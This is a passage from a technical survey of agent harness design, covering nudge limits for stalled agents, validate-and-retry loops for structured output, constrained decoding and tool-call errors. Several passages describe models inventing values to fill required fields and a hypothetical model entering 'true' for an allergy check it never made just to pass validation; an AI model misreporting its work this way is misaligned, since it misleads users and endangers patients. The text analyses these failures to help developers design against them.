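Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, had to set a limit because one of their agents, Letta, never got past certain tasks. They gave it 1,284 tasks in order, simulating a student's year at a university. Many of the tasks depend on something Letta learned much earlier, and it can search its own past conversation. When it stopped without completing a task, the harness told it to continue. With most of the prompts they tried, Letta eventually reached a task with an empty description and searched for the description indefinitely.

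One prompt avoided the problem and also made the agent search less. To run the agent without that prompt, Li and colleagues set the harness to record a task as unfinished and move on after two nudges. The agent then passed 72.8% of the graded tasks at a cost of $94, compared with 71.0% at $45 with the prompt. The extra searching explains much of the cost. The small gain can't be credited to the limit, but without the limit the run would not have reached the remaining tasks.

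A harness can also nudge an agent to end a search. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for processing DNA sequencing data whose harness detects repeated tool calls and tells the model to summarise and finish. The harness sent this message 14 times in six sessions, and it ended the repetition 12 times. In the other two cases, the agent continued until it reached its limit on calls. An agent can ignore a nudge to continue or to stop, so the harness still needs a hard limit.

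Two nudges made sense for Li and colleagues, who had hundreds of other tasks waiting behind one that couldn't be solved. On ExploitBench, the same limit for a whole run might have cut off some of the later gains. A better rule is to count nudges since the agent last produced something new, such as a newly verified capability or a page it hadn't opened before. A repeated search shouldn't reset the count, or an agent like Letta could go on indefinitely. In outline:

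```
def after_stop_response(run):
    if run.nudges_since_new_result < 2:
        return "send a nudge"
    if run.has_automatic_check and run.budget_left:
        return "restart from a summary"
    return "end the run as unfinished"
```

The number two is a starting point that developers should adjust to the cost of a turn and the value of an answer. Having an automatic check matters more than the exact number, because without one each further nudge adds to the pressure on the agent to guess. When a check is in place, a wrong attempt costs only money, so it is reasonable to keep going until the budget runs out or the gains no longer justify the expense.

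The wording of the nudge should also depend on the check. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent should stop because an earlier step has failed. When the instructions stated that a justified stop counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra stopped correctly in 79% of these cases, up from 23%. But it continued in only 67% of the cases where it should have, down from 82%. Permission to stop therefore makes the agent miss some answers it could have found. With an automatic check, there is little reason to accept that loss. The Halvorsen agent has no such check, so its nudge should state that "not found" is an acceptable result.

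## What validate-and-retry repairs

A harness nudges an agent that has delivered nothing. When an agent delivers an answer that doesn't fit the schema, validation produces a list of errors, which the harness can send to the model with a request for another attempt. Pydantic AI and the Claude Agent SDK both do this. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with fixed rules, recommends including the faulty reply in the new prompt as well as the errors, limiting the number of attempts, and stopping early if the model repeats itself.

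In *Why Does Structured Output Fail*, Verma (2026) tested a validate-and-retry loop on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Although 28.2% of attempts failed validation, 97.4% of the runs finished. Almost all the runs that didn't finish came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In those runs, the harness reported a formatting error first and didn't report the fault that ended the run until only one or two attempts were left.

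### Three steps with up to four attempts each

Verma put each question through three steps. The model listed the entities in the question and gave each one an identifier, then stated facts about them, and finally answered the question with a confidence score. Each step had its own schema, and its output went into the prompt for the next step. The models had no tools, so this was a chain of model calls rather than an agent loop, but a harness can validate an agent's final answer in the same way.

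The prompt contained the schema and told the model to return only JSON, without code fences. If validation failed, the harness added the reply and the error to the conversation and asked again, up to three times. The run ended if a step failed four times. Each reply counts as one attempt, so a three-step run takes three to twelve attempts.

Across 973 runs, the models started 2,896 steps. They passed 2,192 of these (75.7%) on the first attempt and another 679 after one or more retries. The other 25 steps never passed, which left 948 finished runs. The loop repaired 96% of the steps that failed at first. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the error messages, since Verma included one in every retry.

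Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failed attempts, and excluding it lowers the overall failure rate from 28.2% to 9.3%. The other eight models failed 229 first attempts and eventually repaired all but one, at least 210 of them with a single retry.

### Similar failure rates, different faults

Verma wrote a program that assigns each failed attempt to one type:

| Failure | What the model returned | Attempts | Share |
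|---|---|---|---|
| Code fence | an object between two lines of backticks, as in a Markdown document | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length | a field outside its length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Pattern | an identifier that breaks the naming rule | 126 | 11.2% |
| Copied schema | the schema itself instead of an object that follows it | 38 | 3.4% |
| Introduction | prose before the object | 9 | 0.8% |
| Unlisted value | a value outside the list of permitted ones | 8 | 0.7% |
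| Parsing | an empty reply | 1 | 0.1% |

The program first checks each reply for fences, introductions and copied schemas, and classifies it by the validator's error only if it finds none of them. A fenced reply therefore counts as fenced whatever else is wrong with it.

As a check, Verma labelled 100 failures by hand without seeing the program's labels, and agreed with it on only 69. The stored validation errors supported the program's labels in the 31 disputed cases. In 18 of them, Verma couldn't tell by reading that a field was too long.

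The most common failure differed between models, even between models that failed about equally often. This table covers the runs with the original schemas:

| Model | Failed attempts | Most common failure | Share of its failures | Finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | code fence | 72.9% | 142 of 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | code fence | 61.2% | 82 of 82 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | copied schema | 72.5% | 70 of 70 |
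| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | length | 64.3% | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | pattern | 66.7% | 69 of 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | pattern | 85.7% | 84 of 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | length | 76.9% | 84 of 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | pattern | 72.7% | 85 of 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | pattern | 88.9% | 82 of 82 |

The last four shares are rough estimates because each is based on only 9 to 14 failures. But GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini had 28 to 40 failures each, and a developer who saw only their failure rates would have no reason to treat them differently.

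GPT-4o copied the schema in 29 of its 70 first attempts at the final step and never in the other two steps, so a developer would start with the prompt for the final step. The fault did little harm here because one retry fixed each of GPT-4o's 40 failures, but every retry requires another model call.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts were usually only slightly too long, such as notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250, so the schema's length limits are worth checking. When Verma raised the limits and validated the same 178 stored replies again, the number of failures fell from 28 to 10. Raising the limits is more efficient than retrying if they are just arbitrary round numbers, but if the text has to fit a fixed space in another system, both the limits and the retries have to stay.

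When GPT-4o mini and the GPT-5.6 models broke a rule, it was usually the one for identifiers. An identifier had to be 3 to 31 characters long, start with a lowercase letter, and contain only lowercase letters, digits and underscores. Asked about an entity whose name is a street address, one GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which starts with a digit. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the model had no instruction to choose that name.

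The rule's pattern also includes the length limit, so the validator reports a mismatch whether an identifier breaks the character rule or is too long. A developer who sees many mismatches might therefore relax the character rule when the problem is length. Verma changed the pattern for two GPT-5.6 models to allow identifiers to start with a digit, and the four errors of that kind disappeared. Identifiers still exceeded 31 characters ten times, compared with four times before the change, though these counts are too small to show an increase. Verma recommends a separate length limit so that the error message identifies the cause.

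Failures of the same type can need different treatment. Removing the fence would have fixed 37 of Claude Sonnet 5's 41 fenced replies, but only 290 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 640. The mix of failure types also depends on the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 failed about 21% of attempts on each of Verma's two question sets, but fences made up 81% of these failures on HotpotQA and 25% on FinanceBench, a set of financial questions.

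Switching to a newer model isn't a dependable fix either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fenced none of its 502 replies, but its successor fenced about one in eight.

### How a fence hid the length limit

Claude Haiku 4.5 started 475 steps and fenced its first reply in all of them, although the prompt had told it not to. Verma's totals show what happened at each attempt:

| Attempt | Replies | Fenced | Passed | Pass rate |
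|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 475 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 475 | 165 | 240 | 51% |
| 3 | 235 | 0 | 91 | 39% |
| 4 | 144 | 0 | 120 | 83% |

The model eventually passed 451 steps and never passed the other 24. In all 24, a field was still over its length limit at the end, and the same field had been too long in the first reply. Twenty-three of these failures were in the second step, where the model had to state facts.

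The error message left this out because the validator runs its checks in order. It first parses the text as JSON, then checks each field, and finally checks rules that connect several fields, such as whether a stated count matches the length of a list. A code fence makes the parsing fail at the first character, so the validator has no fields to check and can report only that the text isn't valid JSON.

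In 23 of the 24 failed steps, the attempts followed the same sequence. The lengths in this example are invented, for a field with a limit of 250 characters:

| Attempt | Reply | Error in the message that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fenced, 310 characters in the field | invalid JSON |
| 2 | fenced, 310 characters | invalid JSON |
| 3 | no fence, 300 characters | the field may have at most 250 characters |
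| 4 | no fence, 265 characters | none, because the run ends |

The model had four attempts, but it received the error for an overlong field only before the last one. In the remaining case, it dropped the fence one attempt earlier and received the length error twice. The schema in the prompt had included the limits from the start, but until the length error arrived, nothing indicated that the model's text exceeded them.

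A hidden error usually led to extra attempts but didn't make the whole run fail. Across all models, Verma's harness sent 1,101 retry messages, and 354 of them reported only a parsing error although the object inside the fence also broke the schema. These messages affected 218 steps, 194 of which still passed within the limit of four attempts. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the extra attempts brought the total to 9.36 per finished run, compared with the three needed if nothing failed.

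Errors in single fields can also hide later ones, because Pydantic runs the rules that connect several fields only after every field has passed on its own. A reply with a code fence, an overlong field and a wrong count would need three retries, even if the model corrected each fault as soon as it was reported. Verma found no violations of these connecting rules, but only 2,875 of the 3,997 attempts reached that check.

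Hidden errors can also mislead a developer who is comparing prompts. On HotpotQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 fenced 49.0% of its attempts with the original prompt and 25.0% with one that included an example of a forbidden fence. Failures classified as length errors rose from 14.4% to 22.7% of attempts. The new prompt may have exposed existing length errors rather than made the answers longer, since counting the length errors inside fences as well gives 37.8% with the original prompt and 36.9% with the new one. Verma tested the new prompt later and on fewer questions, so the comparison doesn't show which prompt is better.

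### Writing the message after removing the fence

Verma's proposed remedy is to remove the fence, validate what is inside it, and only then write the retry message. In outline:

```
def check(reply):
    body = remove_fence(reply)
    errors = validate(body, schema)
    if not errors:
        return accept(body)
    if body != reply:
        errors.append("Return the object without a code fence.")
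    return retry_with(errors)
```

Removing the fence and accepting the valid object inside it clearly saves attempts. In the stored replies, 261 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 475 first attempts contained such an object, more than the 240 steps that passed after a retry. Accepting these objects wouldn't have needed another model call.

The second part, reporting the hidden error straight away, is untested. Verma didn't run the pipeline with the improved messages and doesn't claim that they would reduce the number of failed runs.

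Some indirect evidence supports the remedy. Every failure on Claude Haiku 4.5's third attempt was a length error, so all 144 of its fourth attempts followed a message about length. Of these, 120 passed. The model could evidently shorten its text in most cases, although some of these attempts might have passed with a vaguer message. With the remedy, the model would have received the message about length after its first attempt.

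The message didn't help in the remaining 24 cases. GPT-4o mini's only unfinished run failed on a naming rule, the only enforced rule that Verma's prompt had left out. The retry messages stated the required pattern, but the model broke it in three attempts in a row.

A message's content can make a large difference in other tasks. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models plan moves in 50 text games. When the harness listed the permitted commands after rejecting a plan, the models won 36 and 29 games, compared with 14 and 8 when it identified only the failed command. A length limit has no list of alternatives to provide. The nearest equivalent would be to state the limit and the current length, but it is not yet known whether that works as well.

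### What the retry formula predicts

Developers often estimate the benefit of retries by assuming that every attempt has the same chance p of passing, regardless of how earlier attempts went. The chance that k attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In Verma's study, 75.7% of first attempts passed, and each of the three steps allowed four attempts:

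```
one step fails four times:  (1 - 0.757)^4 = 0.0035
one step passes:            1 - 0.0035    = 0.9965
all three steps pass:       0.9965^3      = 0.990
```

The formula predicts that 99.0% of runs finish, which would leave about ten unfinished. In the study, 97.4% finished and 25 runs did not.

Such gaps arise partly because some tasks are harder than others. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% chance of success per attempt and the other half 10%. The average is 50%, so the formula predicts that 75% succeed within two attempts, but only 59% do. After the first attempt, nine out of ten remaining tasks are hard, and the second attempt rarely solves those.

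The effect can be much larger than in Verma's study. Huang also analysed repeated runs of a coding agent on 500 tasks. Each attempt started afresh, without feedback. The agent solved 59.7% of the tasks with one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts about 97% with four attempts, but the agent solved 70.0%.

In Verma's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 steps that never passed. The other eight models passed 90.5% of their first attempts. At that rate, the formula predicts 0.2 failed steps out of 2,421, compared with the one observed.

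For Claude Haiku 4.5, the formula is wrong in the opposite direction. None of its first attempts passed, so p is zero and no number of retries should help, yet it finished 142 of its 166 runs. Its chance of passing rose after the first error message, while the formula keeps p constant. If every model had kept its own first-attempt pass rate throughout, only about 83% of all runs would have finished.

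The overall prediction of 99.0% was therefore close partly by luck. Spreading the failures evenly over all models made it too high, while ignoring what the retries changed made it too low. These two errors may not cancel out elsewhere.

Measuring the pass rate at each attempt separately is safer. If p₁ is the share of steps that pass at the first attempt, p₂ the share of the remaining steps that pass at the second, and so on, then the share that pass within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). For Claude Haiku 4.5, this gives 1 − 1 × 0.495 × 0.613 × 0.167, or 94.9%, which matches the 451 of 475 steps it passed. The match is guaranteed because the formula only restates the counts, but the separate rates help show which retries are worth making.

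Failed attempts may also affect later ones. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) argues that failed replies left in the conversation make later replies worse. Verma's harness left them in, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on its last attempt, so any such effect was weaker than the benefit of the messages or the extra tries.

### When another retry can't help

The third retry repaired 120 of Claude Haiku 4.5's steps. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which the third retry repaired none. Three small open models each converted 320 written patient cases into records with standard medical codes. Of the 960 records, 854 passed validation on the first attempt, 77 passed after one retry, 19 passed after two, and ten still failed after three.

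The difference probably comes from how early the retry messages identified the error. Most of the failures in Shen's study were small departures from the required notation, such as "BD" for "twice daily" where the schema accepted only "BID", and the first retry message identified the field and the rule it had broken. Claude Haiku 4.5 often used its first two retries to fix the code fence, so it needed the third for the length error. A harness that reports the actual fault immediately may need fewer retries.

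In one of Shen's ten remaining failures, a model gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, but the schema allowed only mg, ml, g, mcg and "units", so no retry could produce a record that was both valid and accurate. If the model had written "mg", the record would have passed validation with the wrong unit. A harness should send such a case to a person, as Shen suggests, and the developer should add the missing unit to the schema.

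Another of Shen's rules covers two fields that record whether the patient's allergies and possible drug interactions have been checked. The schema accepts only "true" in both. A model that entered "false" because it had not made the check would get an error message with an instruction to correct the field. The easiest correction would be to enter "true" without making the check, which would be a false statement about patient safety.

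### A repaired answer can still be wrong

Neither Verma nor Shen checked whether the content of the answers was correct. The 97.4% in Verma's study therefore measures how often the output was valid, not how often the models answered correctly. Valid objects often contain wrong values, as in the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) states that parser retries "do not fix wrong valid answers".

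A retry could also damage a correct answer. A model that has to cut a fact from 480 to 400 characters may drop the year or a qualification. If it has to rename an entity, it may choose an identifier that doesn't match the one in an earlier step. Verma's schemas would accept the mismatch because they check the form of each identifier but not whether it refers to the same entity across steps.

The rates may not carry over to other systems. Verma worked alone, wrote both the schemas and the program that classified the failures, and used the first questions in each dataset instead of a random sample. The study used 50 questions from HotpotQA and at most 30 from FinanceBench for each model. With looser length limits, Claude Haiku 4.5 might have finished almost every run. Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, could have prevented many of the failures, but Verma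 left it out.

One fault can hide others whichever questions are used, because any validator that stops at the first parsing error will miss the faults behind it. Whether repairs damage answers is still an open question, but researchers could investigate it with Verma's data. Verma published all the stored replies, including the failed ones, and HotpotQA has reference answers, so researchers could compare the accuracy of answers that passed at once with that of answers that needed a retry, and check whether any correct answers became wrong during the retries.

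## Correct answers that cannot be parsed

A retry repairs a faulty reply after the model has written it. Developers can also try to prevent the fault, either by improving the prompt or by blocking invalid tokens as the model writes. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on mathematics problems.

Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, correctly answered 88.4% of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The required format was a JSON object with two fields, `reasoning` and `answer`, but Gemma put a Markdown code fence around every object, so the parser rejected all 1,319 replies.

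### Rewriting the prompt from observed failures

Galeone and colleagues built an optimiser, AloLab, that looks for such faults by running the model. It starts from a short hand-written prompt and works in rounds:

1. It sends a set of practice problems to the model (150 for GSM8K).
2. Ordinary code checks whether each reply parses and whether its answer is correct.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the replies and their scores, then lists recurring failures and patterns worth keeping.
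4. In another call, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrites the prompt, using that list and the history of earlier versions.

AloLab rewrites the prompt three times and keeps whichever of the four versions scores best on a separate validation set. It needs practice problems with known answers, but not access to the model's weights.

For Gemma, the first rewrite added an instruction to output only the raw object, without Markdown. On the validation set, this raised usable accuracy, the share of replies that are both correct and parseable, from 0% to about 80%. The table shows usable accuracy on the GSM8K test questions, with AloLab's figures averaged over five runs:

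| Model | Hand-written prompt | Constrained decoding, no system prompt | Constrained decoding, system prompt | AloLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 15.3% | 22.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 46.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | – | – | 95.2% |

GPT-4o failed in the same way as Gemma, so the fault isn't limited to small models. Galeone and colleagues didn't test Verma's proposal to remove the fence with code. That would probably have recovered most of the loss, since a more forgiving parser found correct answers in 88.4% of Gemma's original replies and 95.7% of GPT-4o's. Both figures are slightly higher than AloLab achieved with the same model.

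A code fence around an answer is a problem only if the parser doesn't expect one. In *LLMSR@XLLM25*, Li, Wan and Sui (2025) put fences around the example answers in their prompt and told the model to return only valid JSON. Together, these changes cut the share of unparseable replies from 16% to 2%.

AloLab was more useful on MATH, a harder problem set whose answers often contain fractions and roots. The hand-written prompt suggested LaTeX, a notation in which commands start with a backslash. Backslashes have a special meaning in JSON, so a raw `\sqrt` makes the object invalid. `\frac` can do more harm, because JSON accepts `\f` as a control character, so the object still parses but the expression is damaged. AloLab's prompt for Llama replaced LaTeX with plain text such as `sqrt(5)`. Llama's usable accuracy rose from 8.5% to an average of 40.0%, while Gemma's rose from 0% to 40.2% and Qwen's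 from 0% to 34.3%.

The optimiser sometimes failed. One of Qwen's five GSM8K runs ended no better than the hand-written prompt, and two of its MATH runs ended near zero because the model doubled its backslashes. When Claude 3 Haiku replaced Sonnet 4.5, Llama's GSM8K average fell from 84.2% to 61.0%, and three of the five runs stayed below 50%. Withholding the description of the model being tuned lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average, so the useful information was evidently in the failed replies, which a developer can also read.

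### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the decoder picks one. According to JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, constrained decoding restricts this choice by first working out every path that the schema allows, then filtering out tokens that would leave those paths.

Suppose an agent has to report whether Halvorsen Instruments still exists, using this schema:

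```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"status": {"enum": ["active", "dissolved"]}},
 "required": ["status"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid text. Ignoring optional spaces, the grammar is:

```
object = '{"status": "' value '"}'
value  = 'active' | 'dissolved'
```

At the start, the grammar allows only `{"status": "`. Even if the model gives a code fence a probability of 90%, the decoder sets that to zero. When it reaches the value, the decoder blocks every word except the two in the list and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With invented numbers, and treating each word as one token:

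| Next token | Model's probability | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| `unknown` | 0.60 | 0 |
| `active` | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.71 |
| `dissolved` | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.35 = 0.29 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0 |

Only `"}` can follow the value, and it completes the object. The format is now certain to be valid, but the content has also changed. The model's most likely answer was "unknown", which the schema doesn't allow, so the caller will probably receive "active" with nothing to indicate the uncertainty.

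The decoder blocks tokens one at a time, without checking what output the remaining ones will produce. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model about to write "89,000" in a field that allows only digits. With the comma blocked, the model might write a zero in its place and produce 890000.

Some software represents the schema as a finite-state machine, which is simpler than a full grammar. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, these machines generally can't handle recursive structures, such as a menu that contains other menus, so OpenAI uses a grammar.

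Constrained decoding can slow generation or speed it up, depending on the software. Galeone and colleagues found that it took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as ordinary generation. But in tests by Geng and colleagues, the Guidance framework took 6 to 10 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the unconstrained model and 30 to 47 for Outlines, another framework. Guidance inserts text such as `{"status": "` directly when the grammar leaves no choice.

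### Rules that the decoder can't enforce

A decoder can enforce only what the schema expresses. JSON Schema, the usual language for schemas, can require a field when another field has a fixed value, but it has no standard way to compare the values of two fields. It therefore can't ensure that a firm's closing date is later than its opening date. It also can't check whether the agent opened the page it cites.

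*Record Sufficiency* (2026) tests this limit on 164 deliberately damaged records of decisions. Schema validation rejected the 51 that lacked a required field and accepted the other 113, which had emptied fields, missing extensions or broken links between fields. The author chose the defects, so the figures show which kinds validation misses, but not how often it misses real errors.

Software may not enforce everything in the schema either. Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 schemas from real projects and tested six frameworks. The table shows the share of schemas for which each framework produced valid output. The commercial services used different models from the open frameworks, so comparisons between the two groups are only approximate.

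| Framework | Function-call schemas | Easy GitHub schemas | Hard GitHub schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% |

The low figures have different causes. OpenAI rejected most of the hard schemas, but its output was valid for every schema it accepted. Outlines often timed out. XGrammar accepted more schemas but didn't always enforce them. In a separate suite covering 45 groups of schema features, XGrammar let through invalid objects in 38 groups, while Guidance did so in one.

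An explicit rejection is easier to handle than a silently ignored rule, because the developer can simplify the schema before release. Ordinary validation is still useful after constrained decoding, because some rules may be silently ignored. These results date from January 2025, and newer versions may support more features.

### Whether format limits harm reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format requirements make models reason worse. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B answered 75.1% of questions correctly in plain text but only 48.9% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. The researchers used another model to extract the answers, so parsing errors explain little of the gap.

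One cause was the order of the fields. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't improve the answer. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as plain text or better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

Will Kurt of dottxt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, replied that the study had used poor prompts and schemas. Geng and colleagues used Kurt's prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and found that constrained decoding raised its GSM8K score slightly, from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the framework.

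Neither result separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the two in tests of six open models on mathematics, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing from the request. However, the accuracy of one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, collapsed when the decoder enforced XML, and it often wrote a placeholder instead of solving the problem. This did not happen with JSON.

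In the newest test, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, gave models the same prompt with and without enforcement, and enforcement usually improved the scores. They also offer a proof that it can't hurt under certain conditions. If Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, then:

```
P(correct answer, constrained) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ)
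```

Each Z is at most one, so dividing by it cannot lower the probability. The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer and that the model has already done the same reasoning in both cases. In the Halvorsen example, the proof would fail if "unknown" were correct.

Lee and colleagues found a small loss from enforcement where Nguyen and colleagues found gains, partly because they scored replies that didn't parse in different ways. Lee and colleagues extracted the answer by another method, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted the reply as wrong. The first approach measures reasoning, and the second measures whether a program can use the result. Enforcement helps much more on the second measure, especially with a model like Gemma, whose score on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86.7% in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

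That is far above the 15% to 23% that Galeone and colleagues reported for constrained decoding with the same model and benchmark. The likely reason is that their constrained runs never asked for JSON in the prompt, so only the decoder imposed the format. More than half of Gemma's outputs without a system prompt were exact duplicates. Lee and colleagues left this combination out of their study because it produced incoherent text. The low figures in the first table are therefore a reason to ask for a format when enforcing it, but they don't show that a rewritten prompt beats constrained decoding in general.

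Very small models may still lose accuracy when the decoder enforces a schema. *The Constraint Tax* reports that models with under three billion parameters fell from 19.7% to 11.0% correct under an enforced answer-only schema, while valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. In a calendar task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced valid objects every time with or without enforcement, but the share that would have scheduled the right meeting fell from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were in the duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

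The calendar result is puzzling because blocking only invalid tokens should change almost nothing if the objects are already valid. The prompts may have differed, or the decoder may have enforced stricter rules than the schema, such as a fixed field order. Either way, validation would not have caught these errors.

Other evidence is mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model's accuracy fell from 50% to 38% when it had to correct itself under constraints, but the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

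Letting the model reason first and format afterwards is a sensible precaution. Lee and colleagues did this with two calls, one for a free-text answer and one to reformat it. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues used one call, enforcing the format only after the model had finished reasoning. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% this way and 2.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON object. Gemma gained 13 points on that task and nothing on GSM8K. The one-call method added fewer than 15 tokens per reply.

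None of these tests used an agent loop. An agent does much of its reasoning in turns before it writes the final object, so it may lose less accuracy. Even so, a developer can put the reasoning field before the answer field with almost no effort.

### Required fields with nothing to put in them

A parser can detect a malformed reply. If constrained decoding makes every reply valid, any remaining errors are in the content, which the parser can't check.

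*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) gives examples from five small models and 14 tasks. Enforcing the schema made every output valid and corrected many values, such as prices that the models had written as text. But when a task called for a web search and an email, Qwen3 0.6B requested only the search, and its output passed because the schema required at least one call. Llama 3.2 1B requested both and received full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

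The risk is greatest when the information doesn't exist. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models forms to fill in from sources that didn't contain the answer. When the fields were required, ten of thirteen models invented content every time. In one test, a model had to choose a customer's mood from a fixed list, using a support ticket with no message from the customer. It chose a mood in all 20 trials, for example reporting "frustrated" because the ticket was high priority. When asked for a quotation in a free-text field, the same model never invented one and wrote that none was available.

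So the model could recognise that information was missing, but the list had no option for reporting this. Telling models not to invent anything didn't help much, except with Phi-4 and Claude Opus. In the customer test, Claude Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned a JSON object in its own format with the status "insufficient_data". A decoder that enforced the original schema would have blocked both kinds of response.

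Minimum counts create similar pressure. *Padding to k* (2026) reports that open models pad their lists when the schema requires a minimum number of entries. Some prompts include instructions to add filler. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instructs models to use the first permitted value when they can't find a required one. Under that instruction, an unreadable document would produce "active" with the Halvorsen schema, the same output as a document that clearly shows the firm still exists.

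### Letting the model report a missing value

The simplest remedy is to let the field be absent or empty. dottxt's *optional vs null* distinguishes the two. An optional field may be missing, which means nobody asked or the question doesn't apply. A nullable field is always present but may contain `null`, which means the answer is unknown. For a founding year that the agent must look for, `null` is the better choice because the agent can't skip the field. OpenAI's strict mode has no optional fields, and a post on its forum, *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs*, quotes OpenAI's advice to simulate them with `null`.

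A bare `null` still doesn't show what the agent did to find the answer. A schema can ask for this in a separate object for unsuccessful searches, like the second output type in Pydantic's examples:

```
{"anyOf": [
  {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"status": {"const": "found"},
                  "year":   {"type": "integer"},
                  "source": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["status", "year", "source"],
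   "additionalProperties": false},
  {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"status":   {"const": "not_found"},
                  "searched": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["status", "searched"],
   "additionalProperties": false}]}
```

If the decoder supports this schema, the model can't combine "not_found" with a year, but it can still choose "found" and invent a year. Usman found that a check for required lists without a "not found" value would have flagged every case in which models invented a value 100% of the time. However, open models rarely used a "not found" value when the schema offered one. Schemas need this option, but developers can't assume that a model will use it.

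They can find out by including questions without answers in their tests, with scoring that gives credit for leaving those answers blank. Ferguson and colleagues' *ExtractBench* (2026) counts invented values separately from omissions, since the two errors can have different consequences. A different benchmark for business documents, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), gives credit for a correct `null` and penalises an invented value.

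The output format still needs a "not found" option when a separate call does the formatting, because that call has to fill every required field.

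## After a failed tool call or an invalid action

Constrained decoding can guarantee the form of an agent's final answer, but the content depends on tool calls made earlier in the run, and these can fail. If the Halvorsen agent calls `open_page` and doesn't get the firm's history page, any of four events could be the cause:

| Event | Example | Did the tool run? | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
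| Network fault | the request times out, or the server is overloaded | perhaps | repeat the call, if running it twice does no harm |
| Bad arguments | the call names no page | no | correct the arguments |
| Forbidden action | the call is well formed, but the page needs a login that the agent lacks | no | try another route or report the obstacle |
| Wrong or empty content | the tool returns a blank page or an outdated copy, with no error | yes | check against another source |

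*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts error messages by the action they require. An agent should repeat the same request after a transient error, correct the request after a fixable one, and report an unrecoverable one to the user. The paper classes some errors, such as a missing file, as ambiguous because the right response depends on the task. A tool may also return wrong or empty content without an error message, and a harness that checks only for errors then passes it on as a normal result.

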